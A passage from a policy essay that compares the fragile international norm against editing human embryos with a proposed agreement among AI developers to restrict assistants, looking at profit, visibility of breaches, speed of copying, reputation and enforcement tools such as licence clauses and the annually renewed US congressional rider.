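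The technology has also improved. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, on human embryos that it didn't intend to implant. The embryos had no large deletions, but most were mosaics, and they stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. The team called clinical use premature. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that an informal "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that the experiment "kind of opens the floodgates" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). Egli disagrees because he thinks the toxicity his team found can't be justified without a medical need.

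### Why there was no wave of imitators

On an optimistic reading, a norm can survive a breach. He Jiankui showed that a small team could do the experiment, but other scientists didn't copy him. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who worked on embryo editing in Oregon, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign that people wanted to take it to the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025.

The pessimistic interpretation is that hardly anybody had a reason to copy him. The method was unsafe, and most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The table compares assistants with embryo editing as it stood before and after the start-ups.

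| | Embryo editing, 2018–2024 | Embryo editing, late 2026 | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Almost none | Investment but no sales | Billions of dollars in revenue, large expected profits |
| Capable actors | Many laboratories, with unreliable tools | Many laboratories, with better tools | A few leading developers, plus users of open-weight models |
| Visibility of a breach | Low unless somebody talks | Low for a discreet clinic | High at launch, low during training |
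| Speed of copying | Nine months or more per birth | Nine months or more per birth | Weeks to convert a model, months to build a product |
| Defector's reputation | Ruined | Some investors approve | Customers may be grateful |

**Profit** is the biggest difference. A 2019 analysis cited by Undark estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would be to couples whose embryos were all certain to inherit one of 19 disorders. Even if each couple paid $100,000, a company would earn at most about $1.2 million a year. OpenAI earns $5 billion a quarter from consumers, which is about $1.2 million every half hour. The embryo norm is therefore weak evidence about whether companies can resist a large temptation. In the payoff model, d was barely higher than c for most laboratories, and for many it was probably lower.

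He Jiankui's breach also took nothing from his competitors. A fertility clinic in Boston had as many patients after the twins were born as before. Embryologists could simply condemn him and carry on. An assistant from A would take customers from B, so the agreement needs to penalize A heavily enough for B to stay in.

The **number of capable actors** seems to matter less than the gain from cheating. Suppose 1,000 laboratories and clinics could have attempted the experiment (an invented number). One known breach in the 11 years since the 2015 summit is a rate of one per 11,000 laboratory-years. At the same rate, ten AI companies would average about 1,100 years between breaches. That figure is not credible, because the companies face a far stronger temptation. Having few members makes inspections cheaper, but the agreement still needs to reduce the gain from cheating.

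The 2018 breach became public because He Jiankui wanted fame, so he had to tell people about it. A clinic that only wanted fees could keep quiet, and an edited child looks like any other, so there may have been breaches that nobody has heard about. With AI, the hard case for inspectors is a member that uses a human model privately, for example to negotiate contracts or target its advertising, since it can profit without launching a product.

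Embryo editing is slow to copy because every attempt requires a pregnancy, and it takes years to learn whether the child is healthy. Governments had time to prosecute the first offender and change their laws before a second could learn much from him. Members of a restriction agreement would have weeks or months to respond to a defector, so they should settle the penalties in advance and give a regulator the power to suspend a product during an investigation.

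**Reputation** was probably the strongest deterrent after He Jiankui was punished. Scientists depend on other scientists for jobs, grants and publication. A report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who privately favour a more liberal approach to editing embryos but, with his fate in mind, are too timid to say so. A company that launches a popular assistant depends much more on its customers, who didn't punish OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT while Google held back. Members could partly compensate for this by holding executives and senior researchers personally liable, since individuals have careers to lose.

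AI developers could also borrow a safeguard from gene-editing licences. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for editing the human germline. A company that breaks this rule risks losing tools it needs for lawful products. AI developers mostly don't need a patent licence to train a model, but they need chips and data centres, so suppliers could put a similar restriction in their contracts. If those suppliers compete with each other, a statute should require the clause, for the antitrust reasons given earlier.

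### Whether the cases are becoming more alike

The comparison is more useful now that companies have entered the field. They have investors who expect a return, and the medical market is small, so they have a reason to look for a larger one. About 96,000 American births in 2023 involved IVF. If parents paid $10,000 per child for editing in all these cases, the market would be worth nearly $1 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI's consumers spend in two and a half weeks. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued at a 2025 conference in Berkeley that the real demand was for enhancement, such as smarter or taller babies. Researchers don't know how to deliver this, because such traits depend on many genes and on the environment.

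If enhancement did work, parents might face a dilemma like A's and B's. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Undark that many people would use editing reluctantly, because they feared their child would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Restraint would then disadvantage everyone who kept to it, which it didn't do in 2018.

The companies have also begun looking for ways around the rules. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, and Berry suggested implanting embryos abroad. The Center for Genetics and Society reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Origin Genomics promises to operate only in the United States, but that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal prohibition.

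Still, an embryo-editing company with $30 million and no customers is asking for permission to enter a market, while an AI developer that joined a restriction agreement would have to leave one where it may already serve a billion people. Governments usually find it easier to keep a product off the market than to take it away from people who rely on it. The precedent therefore fits best with an agreement that covers only future systems with much more detailed models of humans and takes effect before anyone sells them.

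The American rider is the safeguard that most needs watching. It lapses unless Congress renews it every year, much like the expiring product rule suggested earlier for assistants. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it within weeks. It has lasted about a decade, but for most of that time no company was lobbying against it. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics said it wanted the rider revised, and others with more money may also push for changes.
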